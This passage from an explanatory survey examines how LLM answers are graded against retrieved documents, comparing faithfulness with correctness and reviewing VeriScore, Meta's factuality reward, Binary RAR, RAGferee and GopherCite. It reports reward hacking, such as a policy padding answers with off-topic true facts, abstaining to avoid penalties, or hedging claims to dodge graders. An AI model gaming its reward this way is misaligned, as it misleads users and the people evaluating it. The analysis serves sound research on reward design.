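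The wording matters even here, because the English translation says the law "purportedly" requires this compensation. Read strictly, a sentence that only reports a claim can be true when the claim is false. A policy could therefore avoid being marked wrong by a correctness grader by attributing every claim to someone, and the user would be no better informed.

For the ham sausage, the annotator found no direct source but accepted the figure as reasonable because ham sausage is fairly high in calories. That reasoning is weak evidence for a specific number, since it would have supported 180 or 280 kcal equally well. The verdict may be right, but a "correct" label in a dataset can mean that the annotator found the claim plausible.

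Ma and colleagues explain that a sentence can be unfaithful but correct when the documents contain misleading information. In the sausage case, the documents seem instead to have lacked the relevant fact, so a grader would only need information from elsewhere to mark the sentence correct. When the documents contradict the sentence, the grader also has to treat them as wrong.

In the cube case, the annotator objected that a cube doesn't help students combine square and round forms. The Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM), the grader that Ma and colleagues trained, also marked the sentence incorrect, but on slightly different grounds, namely the sentence's claims about building skills for complex forms.

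### Hard cases

Suppose a news story from the morning of a bridge collapse lists six workers as missing. If an answer written today states that six workers are missing, it is faithful to the story but no longer true. Correctness depends on the time a sentence refers to, so "On the morning of the collapse, six workers were missing" would still be correct. Ma and colleagues list outdated information among the causes of faithful but incorrect sentences.

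Faithfulness is harder to judge when the documents disagree. If one article blames a fire for the blackout and another blames a loose wire, each explanation is supported by one article and contradicted by the other. Ma and colleagues' instructions to their grader mention conflicting sources under "faithful but incorrect", which can't be right in general, since one of the two articles may well be accurate. The conflict doesn't settle whether either explanation is correct. To judge faithfulness, someone has to choose a rule, such as requiring support from one document, from most of them or from the most reliable one. A faithfulness score over several documents depends on some such rule, even if it is unstated. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes the rule an explicit part of its definition, which includes a reference that encodes what is true, a description of what the model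 can see, and a "conflict policy" that settles contradictions.

A model can also be right by luck. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts a true statement as a hallucination if the model reached it by invalid reasoning, because its correctness is "merely coincidental". By the definitions above, the statement is correct, because they apply to the statement and not to how the model reached it. Luck is still a problem for training, because rewarding a lucky guess makes guessing more likely, and the next guess may be wrong. Graders can't detect luck from one sentence alone. They have to test the model on many questions or examine its reasoning.

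Inference causes the most trouble in practice. Maynez and colleagues exempt anything that a reader can infer from the document, and Adlakha and colleagues do much the same, but how much a reader can infer depends on what the reader already knows. If a document states that a ship lost all power, only a reader who knows something about ships can infer that the crew could not steer normally. In their instructions, Ma and colleagues classify a reasonable inference as "faithful", but they also list "reasonable inference based on the source and common sense" under "unfaithful but correct". Perhaps they meant to separate inferences that need common sense as an extra premise from those that don't, but nearly every inference needs it.

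Experts also disagree about such cases. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators, mostly specialists, marked hallucinations in summaries by ten models. They also labelled text "questionable" if only some people would call it a hallucination, and "benign" if it was clearly a hallucination but one a reader would accept because common sense or general knowledge supports it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators scored 0.75 when separating plainly consistent summaries from plainly bad ones. Agreement fell to 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third class and benign ones counted as consistent. The summaries were deliberately difficult ones on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary text is probably better. A reward model trained on faithfulness labels will inherit some of this noise.

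Bao and colleagues also illustrate the difference between faithfulness and correctness with a passage that claims water has a smell. If a model writes "water is odorless", the sentence is factual but unfaithful to the passage. Under the 2020 rules of Maynez and colleagues, the same sentence would count as not factual because it contradicts the document. Calling it incorrect for that reason treats the passage as the standard of truth.

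### The "1984" example

Ma and colleagues open their paper with a different example, a question about when the novel *1984* was written. The supporting document gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the answer is "1984 was written by George Orwell in 1949". They call this incorrect because Orwell wrote the book in 1948, and they attribute the error to over-reliance on "a correct but misleading external source".

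The answer is wrong, but the diagnosis doesn't fit very well. The document gives the book's publication date, which establishes only that Orwell wrote it no later than 1949. The error comes from misreading the document, not from a fault in it. On a strict reading, the answer is therefore unfaithful as well as incorrect, and a strict faithfulness grader would reject it without knowing anything about Orwell. The answer also names Orwell, whom the document doesn't mention. That part is unfaithful but true, so a single verdict on the sentence covers two different claims.

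Ma and colleagues could reply that real graders aren't strict. A grader might well pass the answer because the title and year match, and under their instructions reasonable inferences count as faithful. Many people would guess that a book published in 1949 was written that year. The example then works as they intend, but only because the grader accepts a bad inference. A better faithfulness grader would fix that, but even a perfect one couldn't catch the E-Commerce Law penalty.

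It could still be over-reliance in another sense. If the policy would have answered 1948 without the document, then the document made its answer worse. Checking this takes a second run without the document, which the example doesn't include. The policy could have answered both faithfully and correctly by saying that the novel came out in 1949, so Orwell had written it by then. This doesn't fully answer the question, but the document doesn't contain a full answer.

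### Is correctness just faithfulness to better sources?

A sceptic might say that faithfulness and correctness are not really distinct. Every check of correctness ends in some piece of evidence, so "correct" seems to mean only "faithful to sources that we trust more". The annotators who rejected the E-Commerce Law sentence had no direct access to legal truth. Ma and colleagues encouraged them to consult web searches, reference works and specialist databases, which are more documents. The case against the engine-room fire also rests on a document, an NTSB report.

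The sceptic is right about how anyone finds out whether a sentence is true, but that is separate from what makes it true. Whether "A loose wire caused the blackout" is true depends on what happened on board the Dali that night. Suppose the NTSB reopened the case next year and found that the wire had been sound and another part had failed. The sentence would have been false all along, even though it was faithful to the first report. If correctness were only faithfulness to the best source, the discovery would have turned a true sentence into a false one, and nobody could say the first report had been mistaken.

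Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, come close to the sceptic's view. Their method, Binary RAR, gives an answer a reward of 1 if a grader finds no contradiction with retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. They define factual correctness as "the consistency between the generated content and reliable sources", which by the definitions used here is faithfulness to documents that must be reliable. Yet they also call the reward "a proxy for true factual correctness", which implies that true correctness is different from what the reward measures.

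There are two gaps, one between the reward and their definition, and another between the definition and the facts. The definition requires evidence to support everything in the answer, but the reward only requires that nothing contradict it. An invented claim about ice in the pier, which the web pages don't mention, fails the definition but receives the full reward. Better checking could close this gap. The second gap exists because reliable sources are sometimes wrong, so no amount of comparison with the same sources will close it.

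*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* suggests a way to view both faithfulness and correctness as comparing a sentence with a reference. They differ in what the reference is. In an artificial setting, such as a game or a simulated database, the designers can specify the whole reference world, so a program can check correctness exactly, but nobody has a complete specification of the real world for checking answers about bridges or laws.

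The sceptic is still right that, in practice, a published "correctness" score always measures agreement with something, whether the judgments of annotators who searched the web, an answer key or another model's knowledge. The score is informative about truth only as far as that evidence is better than the documents the grader started with. If the annotators had looked up the penalty in the same article the policy used, their correctness labels would have measured faithfulness to that article.

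### Two other meanings of "faithful"

Researchers also call a model's written reasoning faithful, in a sense unrelated to documents, if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A grader's reasoning would be unfaithful if it wrote "the source confirms this" when its verdict came from the confident tone of the sentence. Ma and colleagues claim that supervision at each step keeps TRM's reasoning "faithful to its true thought process", but their evidence doesn't show this. They train the model to write reasons like the annotators' and measure whether its verdicts match the labels. A model could write such reasons and match the labels while reaching its verdicts some other way.

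The other meaning concerns what a model does when the documents don't contain the answer. Adlakha and colleagues already counted abstaining as part of faithfulness. They told GPT-3.5 to reply "I don't know" if the passage lacked the answer, and it did so for 98.4% of the Google questions when the passage was irrelevant. But it also did so for 47.4% of them when given the right passage, so either number alone would be misleading.

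*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFaithBench, a benchmark of 3,344 items. Each item has one question and two nearly identical passages, only one of which contains the information needed to answer it. The model is told to answer only from the passage. It passes an item if it answers correctly when given the complete passage and abstains when given the incomplete one. Answering from the incomplete passage is called over-answering, and abstaining on the complete one is called over-abstention.

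They tested 39 models, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. On average across the benchmark, 34 (35 according to the paper's text) over-answered more than they over-abstained. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, passed 64.4% of the items. Reasoning often made over-answering worse. Qwen3.6-27B answered from incomplete passages 27.9% of the time without reasoning and 56.6% with it. But reasoning roughly halved the rate for Qwen3.5-9B, from 32.1% to 17.3%.

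Some of these answers were right because the model already knew the fact. Zhang and colleagues call this "internal knowledge leakage" and found it in every model. In most model families, larger models showed more of it. They suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards partly causes over-answering. If "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing can only help a model's score.

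They also trained models using GRPO with a penalty for both errors, but the results depended heavily on the training data. In one run, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with complete passages only for questions that need several facts and incomplete passages only for questions that need one. It then abstained on 61.7% of the one-fact questions even when the passage contained the answer, and answered 63.4% of the several-fact questions even when the passage didn't. The model had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the passage. Training on both a complete and an incomplete passage for every question raised its pass rate from 39.5% to 75.3% on one-fact questions and from 30.0% to 61.0% on several-fact questions.

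Faithfulness in this sense describes how a model's behaviour changes between two passages, so it isn't a property of any single sentence. It can also conflict with correctness. If the passage is incomplete, a true answer from the model's own knowledge counts as an error. That makes sense as a test of whether the model followed its instructions, but not as a test of truth. One part of the benchmark uses passages with false information, where the expected answer appears to be the false one. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning gave the expected answer 89.6% of the time on the original passages and 54.2% on the falsified ones. By that standard, a model that read a passage blaming the Dali's blackout on a fire would have to name the fire as the cause to get credit.

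## Scoring answers against retrieved documents

Researchers who want answers to be true also grade them against documents, because retrieved text is usually the best evidence a program can collect in a few seconds. The several ways to turn that text into a reward differ most in how they treat a claim that no document mentions.

### Checking claims one at a time

In the usual pipeline, a language model first splits an answer into single-fact claims. Software then searches for evidence on each claim, and a language model checks whether the search results support it. The score is the share of claims that are supported. FActScore introduced this approach in 2023, using Wikipedia as evidence. SAFE and VeriScore, both from 2024, search the web through Google. VeriScore also extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, so it would leave out "the collapse was a tragedy."

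Suppose a policy writes this about the Baltimore bridge: "The containership Dali lost power and hit a pier. A fire in the engine room had caused the blackout, and ice had cracked the pier the winter before." The pipeline would treat it as follows:

| Claim | What the search finds | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The Dali lost power before the impact | The NTSB's report confirms it | yes |
| The Dali hit a pier | News reports confirm it | yes |
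| An engine-room fire caused the blackout | The NTSB's report blames a loose wire | no |
| Ice had cracked the pier the winter before | No page mentions ice | no |

The evidence supports two of the four claims, so the score is 0.5. The evidence contradicts the claim about the fire and does not address the claim about ice, but both claims lower the score by the same amount.

A policy could get a perfect share by writing only "The Dali hit a pier." VeriScore therefore also measures coverage. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, give the formulas: with $S$ supported claims out of $T$, and $K$ as the number of supported claims expected for that kind of question,

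$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If $K$ is 8, the four-claim answer has a share $P$ of 0.5, a coverage $R$ of 0.25 and a combined score of 0.33. The one-claim answer has a share of 1 but a coverage of only 0.125, so its combined score is 0.22. $K$ is the weak point because it is just the median number of supported claims in models' answers to similar questions, which is a poor guide to how many facts a complete answer needs.

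### A reward with three terms

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) at Meta turned VeriScore into a reward for reinforcement learning. They had noticed that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. On six benchmarks of long factual answers, 44.7% of the claims in DeepSeek-R1's answers had support, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They suspect this is because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code does not train models to be factual.

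One obstacle was speed, because the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on about 4,000 questions with four answers each, and grading those 16,000 answers one after another would have taken 22 days. They sent all of an answer's sentences to the claim extractor at once, ran the searches in parallel and checked all the claims together, which reduced the time to under five seconds per answer, or 22 hours in total. The models that checked claims ran on 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as the training used.

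The other obstacle was reward hacking. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores very well on both the share and the number of supported claims.

Their reward has a term for each problem:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference response}],$$

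where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number with support. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. For the last term, a language model compares the answer with a response that the untrained policy wrote to the same question, and the answer earns $\mu$ if it is better. This reference response is only a baseline for quality and may itself be full of mistakes, unlike the reference answers in an answer key.

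With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, three invented cases work out like this, assuming that only the long answer on the topic beats the reference response:

| | Short answer | Long answer | Long answer, off topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Supported claims | 2 | 24 | 27 |
| Plain share | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| $F/(T+1)$ | 0.667 | 0.774 | 0.871 |
| Detail term | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
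| Relevance term | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.678 | 0.906 | 0.904 |

The short answer would score higher on the plain share. The detail term is meant to prevent this, but in this example most of the effect comes from the extra 1 in the denominator. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also limits a perfect one-claim answer to 0.5, while a perfect 50-claim answer gets 0.98.

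The relevance term counts against answers like the one about Wildes, but at this setting it offsets only about three supported claims out of 30. If the off-topic answer had 28 supported claims, it would win.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, with different combinations of the terms. GPT-4o then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original model:

| Terms in the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
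|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy with the share and detail terms has the highest share of supported claims but the least popular answers. It had learned to pad its answers with general truths. Even the policy with only the share term didn't collapse into very short answers, perhaps because of that extra 1.

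The policy trained on share and relevance produced the paper's main results, a fall of 23.1 percentage points in unsupported claims and 23% more supported claims per answer. The detail term was switched off for this policy, so it can't explain the extra detail.

The online reward's main advantage over a simpler method was also in answer quality. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers, and used VeriScore to rank them. The share of supported claims reached 67.8%, almost the same as with the online reward, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. All the shares of supported claims were measured with VeriScore, which was also used to compute the reward, though with different language models inside it. Nobody checked the answers by hand, which by an earlier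 estimate would have cost about $4 each.

### A reward for not contradicting the evidence

Binary RAR, the reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues, is simpler. An answer scores 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved text, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads the whole answer together with eight passages and gives a single verdict, without splitting the answer into claims. This makes grading two to four times as fast as with their version of VeriScore. The four-claim answer about the bridge would score 0 because its claim about the fire contradicts the retrieved text.

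The passages come from pages that Chen, Asai and colleagues saved before training. They took their questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each question, they searched Google using the answer already in WildChat and kept up to ten pages. They don't search again for the policy's own claims, so if it invents a detail on a side topic, the saved pages probably contain nothing to contradict it.

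They trained Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR and, for comparison, with a VeriScore reward:

| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Unsupported claims, WildHallucination | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Unsupported claims, average of the two | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers, average of two tests | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
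| AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The paper's starting point for long answers is 76.2% for biographies alone and 61.9% for biographies combined with WildHallucination, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, places and things. Binary RAR leads the VeriScore reward by 5.9 points on biographies but only 0.3 points on WildHallucination.

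The reward penalises only contradictions, but it also reduced unsupported claims, all of which the test counts as hallucinations. A likely explanation is that an all-or-nothing reward makes every doubtful claim a risk. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting a page, an answer with 30 claims gets the reward 21% of the time, and one with 14 claims gets it 49% of the time. The policy can't predict which of its doubtful claims a page will contradict, so its best strategy is to drop them all. In the biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

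In short answers, the policy learned to answer "I don't know", which contradicts none of the retrieved documents and so earns the full reward. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it abstained 55.2% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and its right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When prompted to guess instead of abstaining, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the drop in right answers came from abstaining rather than from lost knowledge.

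The penalty for drifting away from the reference model, not the reward, stops the policy from abstaining on every question. In one test with a weak penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), the policy began writing very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. In Meta's reward, the detail and relevance terms serve the same purpose.

The comparison behind the AlpacaEval drop doesn't seem quite fair to the VeriScore reward, because Chen, Asai and colleagues describe that reward as the percentage of supported claims and don't mention a relevance term. Meta's own results show that this version makes answers worse and that adding the relevance term fixes the problem. Binary RAR thus appears to have beaten a VeriScore reward that lacked its main safeguard, the relevance term.

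The two rewards differ in what they require of a claim and in whether they give partial credit. To separate these differences, Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a reward equal to the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. The policy exploited it with true but less relevant statements, as it had exploited the share of supported claims. Partial credit lets such padding raise the score. If an answer has two good claims out of four, adding four trivial true claims raises its share from 0.5 to 0.75, but its Binary RAR score stays at 0.

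A VeriScore reward converted to 1 or 0 with a cut-off at 0.5 also hurt quality, as did a 0-to-10 rating from Binary RAR's own verifier. Binary RAR's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from giving one strict verdict on the whole answer, and less from replacing "supported" with "not contradicted".

### Claims that no page mentions

The choice between the two rules still matters for individual claims. Suppose the retrieved pages cover only the Dali's electrical fault, and two answers each add a claim that no page mentions. One says that six highway workers died, which is true, and the other says that ice had cracked the pier, which is false.

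| Claim | True? | If claims need support | If claims must not be contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six highway workers died | yes | counts against the answer | passes |
| Ice had cracked the pier | no | counts against the answer | passes |

Neither rule can distinguish the true claim from the invented one, because the retrieved documents contain no evidence on either. One rule therefore penalises the true claim along with the invented one, while the other accepts both.

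Whether to penalise claims that the retrieved documents don't support depends on how often such claims are true. Over 90% of the unsupported additions were false in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, which favours requiring support. About half were true in the summaries that Cao and colleagues studied, which makes the choice much harder.

How much it matters that no page supports a claim also depends on the search. If an answer giving a minor politician's biography mentions a brother and no page does, that means very little. If an answer mentions a cracked pier in a heavily investigated bridge collapse and no page does, the claim is probably false. Neither rule distinguishes these cases, though a person checking the answer would.

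The two mistakes also differ in size. Under Meta's reward, adding one true claim that the retrieved documents don't mention to an answer with ten supported claims lowers the first term from 10/11 to 10/12, or by about 0.08. This small penalty recurs whenever the search misses something, so over many answers the policy learns to favor facts that are easy to find online. Binary RAR doesn't penalize a claim the documents don't mention, whether it is true or false.

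When a search returns only irrelevant pages, it does little harm under either rule. All answers to the question get about the same factuality score, so the model learns nothing about facts from that question under GRPO. A search that partly fails is worse for the support rule, because an answer's score then depends partly on which of its claims the search happened to cover.

### Reward models trained on pairs of answers

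Meta's reward and Binary RAR grade answers that the policy writes from memory. In many products, the policy instead receives documents along with the question. For that setting, researchers have trained reward models that take the question, the documents and an answer and produce a single score, without first extracting claims.

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained reward models to score answers against retrieved documents, using 4,000 pairs of answers. They took real search queries with their documents, had 15 language models answer them, and used DeepSeek-V3 to label the answers. The preferred answer in each pair addresses the question and agrees with the documents. The rejected one either doesn't address the question or departs from the documents, possibly because the model relied on its own knowledge. In a tenth of the pairs, the documents lack the needed information and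 the preferred response is a refusal to answer.

On ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers based on documents, Coman and colleagues' best model picked the better answer 75.2% of the time. The best general reward model they tested with the same kind of scoring did so 59.7% of the time, despite having 20 times as much training data. When they trained their model without the documents, it scored only 56.9%, so its advantage comes from using them. The gap was widest where the documents didn't contain the answer, with their model choosing the refusal 81.6% of the time and the general model choosing it 23.2% of the time.

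One of these refusals shows what the training rewards. The question is what "mTOR" stands for, but the document is about a hormone and never mentions mTOR. The rejected answer notes this, then correctly gives "mechanistic Target of Rapamycin". The preferred answer says that the document doesn't define the term, but happens to mention the mechanistic target of rapamycin while explaining what information is missing. The RAGferee model chose the refusal, as the benchmark requires, although the rejected answer would be more useful to someone who only wanted to know what the letters stand for.

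*OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) has an even more explicit labelling rule, which says that an answer should follow the documents when they contradict the model's own knowledge. OpenAI's o3 labelled 33,000 pairs of answers using this rule and criteria for completeness, brevity and citations. The resulting reward model agreed with o3's labels on 85.9% of test pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model.

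Zhang, Song and colleagues then used their reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B. The o3 model preferred the trained policy's answers 87.7% of the time, as expected, since o3 had also made the training labels. Better evidence comes from HotpotQA, whose questions have known answers and require facts from several documents. Accuracy there rose from 38.3% to 48.1%. Training a policy to use its documents well can therefore make it more correct when the documents contain the right answer.

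*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 45 reward models judge document-based answers. Its 1,485 pairs of answers cover difficulties such as combining several documents, citing the right passage and abstaining when the documents fall short. Four commercial language models rated the answers to decide which was better in each pair, and their ratings correlated well with human ones (0.84, where 1 is perfect). The best reward model, with 70 billion parameters, picked the better answer 78.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 69.2%, and random choice would give 50%. Several of these models score above 90% on general tests, so ordinary preference data doesn't seem to train models very well to judge answers against documents.

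### Labelling the reasoning instead of rewarding the answer

Luo and colleagues use retrieved documents differently. In their method, calibration-aware generation, the model reasons as usual and can consider doubtful ideas, but it marks each step as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer only on the reliable steps.

To create the training data, a model wrote reasoning and an answer, and VeriScore checked each step of the reasoning against retrieved documents. A step counts as reliable if its share of supported claims reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything that depended on an unreliable step, without adding new information. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns from these examples by ordinary fine-tuning, without a reward, so the documents are used only once,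 to make the labels.

The threshold reflects how bad a false statement is compared with the benefit of a true one. If a true step is worth $u_1$ and a false one costs $u_2$, it pays to include a step when its probability of being true is at least

$$\tau = \frac{u_2}{u_1 + u_2}.$$

Luo and colleagues got their best results with thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.4, a false step subtracts only two-thirds as much as a true step adds, and a step can count as reliable even if more than half of its claims lack support. This threshold seems lenient for medical or legal questions.

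They compared their method with both rewards on five benchmarks of long answers. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B, with the share, coverage and combined score defined as in VeriScore:

| Training | Share supported | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
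| The same, with further training from a larger model | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |

Calibration-aware generation performs best, though with somewhat lower coverage. Its answers are also much shorter, which reduced the time to write one by 37%. But the rewards do suspiciously badly here. On biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's share of supported claims from 23.8% to 54.2%, whereas in the runs by Luo and colleagues the share fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%.

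The two teams used different training questions and different models to check the claims, which might explain part of the difference. Still, the rival method gained 30 points in its inventors' tests and nothing in this comparison, so it is a weak baseline here. The results are good evidence that marking unreliable steps helps, but they don't show that it works better than a well-tuned reward.

### When the retrieved page is wrong

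All of these methods treat the retrieved text as correct. Suppose the search returns only an early news story that attributes the Dali's blackout to a fire. Three answers make the same three claims that the story supports. The first adds that a loose wire caused the blackout, the second adds that a fire did, and the third gives no cause.

| Reward | Loose wire (true) | Fire (false) | No cause given |
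|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta's reward with $\lambda = 0$, before any relevance bonus | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Binary RAR | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The true answer ranks last under every reward. Meta's reward also scores the false answer higher than the one that leaves out the cause. Binary RAR scores those two equally, so it doesn't push the policy towards the false answer when the policy could leave the cause out, but it gives the true answer no reward because one true claim contradicts the page. The relevance bonus in Meta's reward could help the true answer only if the other answers didn't earn it, and even then 0.70 would be lower than 0.80.

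The outcome changes if the search also finds the NTSB's report. A pipeline that checks each claim separately could find support for both the wire and the fire, and would then give both answers full reward. Under Binary RAR's instructions, the verifier must treat anything that contradicts the search results as an error. If it followed them literally, it would give 0 to both of these answers and 1 to the answer that names no cause. In practice it would probably follow one of the pages, but it is hard to predict which.

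One inaccurate page won't do much damage when training covers thousands of questions. A popular misconception is more harmful because many pages repeat it, so the policy would keep receiving the same wrong verdict. Since the policy answers from memory, training would gradually make it less likely to give an answer it previously got right.

Calibration-aware generation has the same weakness at an earlier stage. VeriScore would label the step about the wire unreliable and the step about the fire reliable, GPT-5 would edit the answer accordingly, and the model would learn to withhold the true cause.

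The labels used to train reward models on pairs favor the answer that blames the fire. Jin and colleagues tested this directly in their benchmark. They had GPT-4o write documents containing false information, and counted the true answer as better than one based on those documents. The four RAGferee models chose the true answer only 37.0% to 48.4% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Coman and colleagues blame their models' poor results on the benchmark, which they think mostly measures general preferences. Removing the documents lowered the overall accuracy of general reward models by only three to five points, which supports their view. But a simpler explanation for the results on pairs with false documents is that the RAGferee models chose answers as they had been trained to. When Coman and colleagues removed the documents, the same four models chose the true answer 65.8% to 72.3%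 of the time.

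## Does grading against documents teach over-reliance?

The RAGferee results concern only the grader. A further worry is that a grader trained to check agreement with documents also changes the policy, which may learn to follow documents even where its own knowledge is better. The argument that grading against documents teaches this over-reliance has four premises:

1. Supporting documents are sometimes false, outdated or off the point.
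2. A grader that checks only agreement with the documents rewards the resulting errors and penalises true statements that the documents lack.
3. Training on that reward makes the policy defer to documents.
4. Deference costs accuracy.

The over-reliance argument applies only to policies that read documents before they answer. The policies trained with VeriScore or Binary RAR answer without reading documents, so they have none to over-rely on. Grading against an inaccurate page can still teach them errors, which is a separate problem from over-reliance.

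### Supported but false

GopherCite, a question-answering model from DeepMind with 280 billion parameters, was an early system of this kind (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). It backs its answers with word-for-word quotes from web pages so that users can check them. Software sends the user's question to Google and gives the model the resulting pages. The model then writes many candidate answers, each with a quote. While the model is writing a quote, the software allows only text that appears in the page. A reward model scores the candidates, and the user sees the best one.

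The reward model learned from paid raters, who saw a question with two answers and their quotes. The raters judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred. Menick and colleagues used only raters whose choices agreed well with their own, and collected 33,242 rated pairs.

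The scalar reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained to predict, with equal weight, which answer the raters preferred and whether an answer was both supported and plausible. Like the raters, it was given the quote but not the rest of the page, so it could not detect a quote taken out of context. Its scores were used to train the policy by reinforcement learning, to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers, and to decide when the system should reply "I don't know".

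The system worked well by its own standard. On 115 questions that people had typed into Google, raters judged 80% of the best version's answers to be supported and plausible, compared with 83.5% for the dataset's own answers and evidence, which people had selected. On 121 questions that asked for an explanation, the best version reached 67%. When the system declined the 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, its results on the two sets rose above 90% and 80%, respectively.

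Menick and colleagues then used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to draw false answers from people and models. Raters graded the same answers in two ways. In one test, they saw the quotes and judged support and plausibility as before. In the other, they saw the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotes, and judged whether each answer was literally true and whether it was informative.

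| | Gopher, the original model | GopherCite |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and plausible | – | 59.3% |
| Truthful | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |

Most of GopherCite's answers had convincing support, but fewer than a quarter were true. The original model was truthful more often, probably because more of its answers were vague. Vague answers are rarely false, but they tell the user little.

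When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article on the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen burn such houses. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible.

Neither page contains an error. One reports a slogan and the other describes a novel, so on a strict definition neither supports the answer. The raters were supposed to reject any answer they knew to be false, but their comments suggest that they noticed the problem and passed the answers anyway. Menick and colleagues say that the training data had not covered such cases. As with the question about *1984*, a stricter check of faithfulness would have caught these mistakes.

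A stricter check would not help with true answers that no page supports. Menick and colleagues point out that if no page states that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, a model that gives this answer has nothing to quote. It is easier to find a quote against a widespread myth than against a falsehood too silly for anyone to have debunked. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, for example, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the ten-percent myth. Menick and colleagues also give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which is true, but a quote could support it only by listing every president's occupation.

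This is good evidence that grading answers for support can reward false answers and penalise true ones. But the 37-point gap between "supported and plausible" and "truthful and informative" comes from questions chosen to be misleading, and Menick and colleagues report no truthfulness score for the ordinary Google questions. The test also didn't involve reinforcement learning. The reward model picked the best of 16 answers from a policy that had only been fine-tuned on answers the raters approved of. The result is therefore evidence about which answers the reward model scores highly, and much less about what a policy learns from those scores.

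It is harder to establish how often the documents themselves are wrong. GopherCite used whatever Google returned. Menick and colleagues argue that a list of trusted sites would not solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every question. Any such errors would carry over into OpenRM's training labels.

### Accurate passages that mislead

Documents can mislead a model even when everything in them is true. In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a policy answers from memory and a second model then reads the answer alongside three Wikipedia passages and keeps or changes it. When asked which of tennis's four Grand Slam tournaments Pete Sampras did not win in the 20th century, the policy correctly answered the French Open. The retrieved passages focused on a match that Sampras lost at Wimbledon in 1996, and the second model changed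 the answer to Wimbledon.

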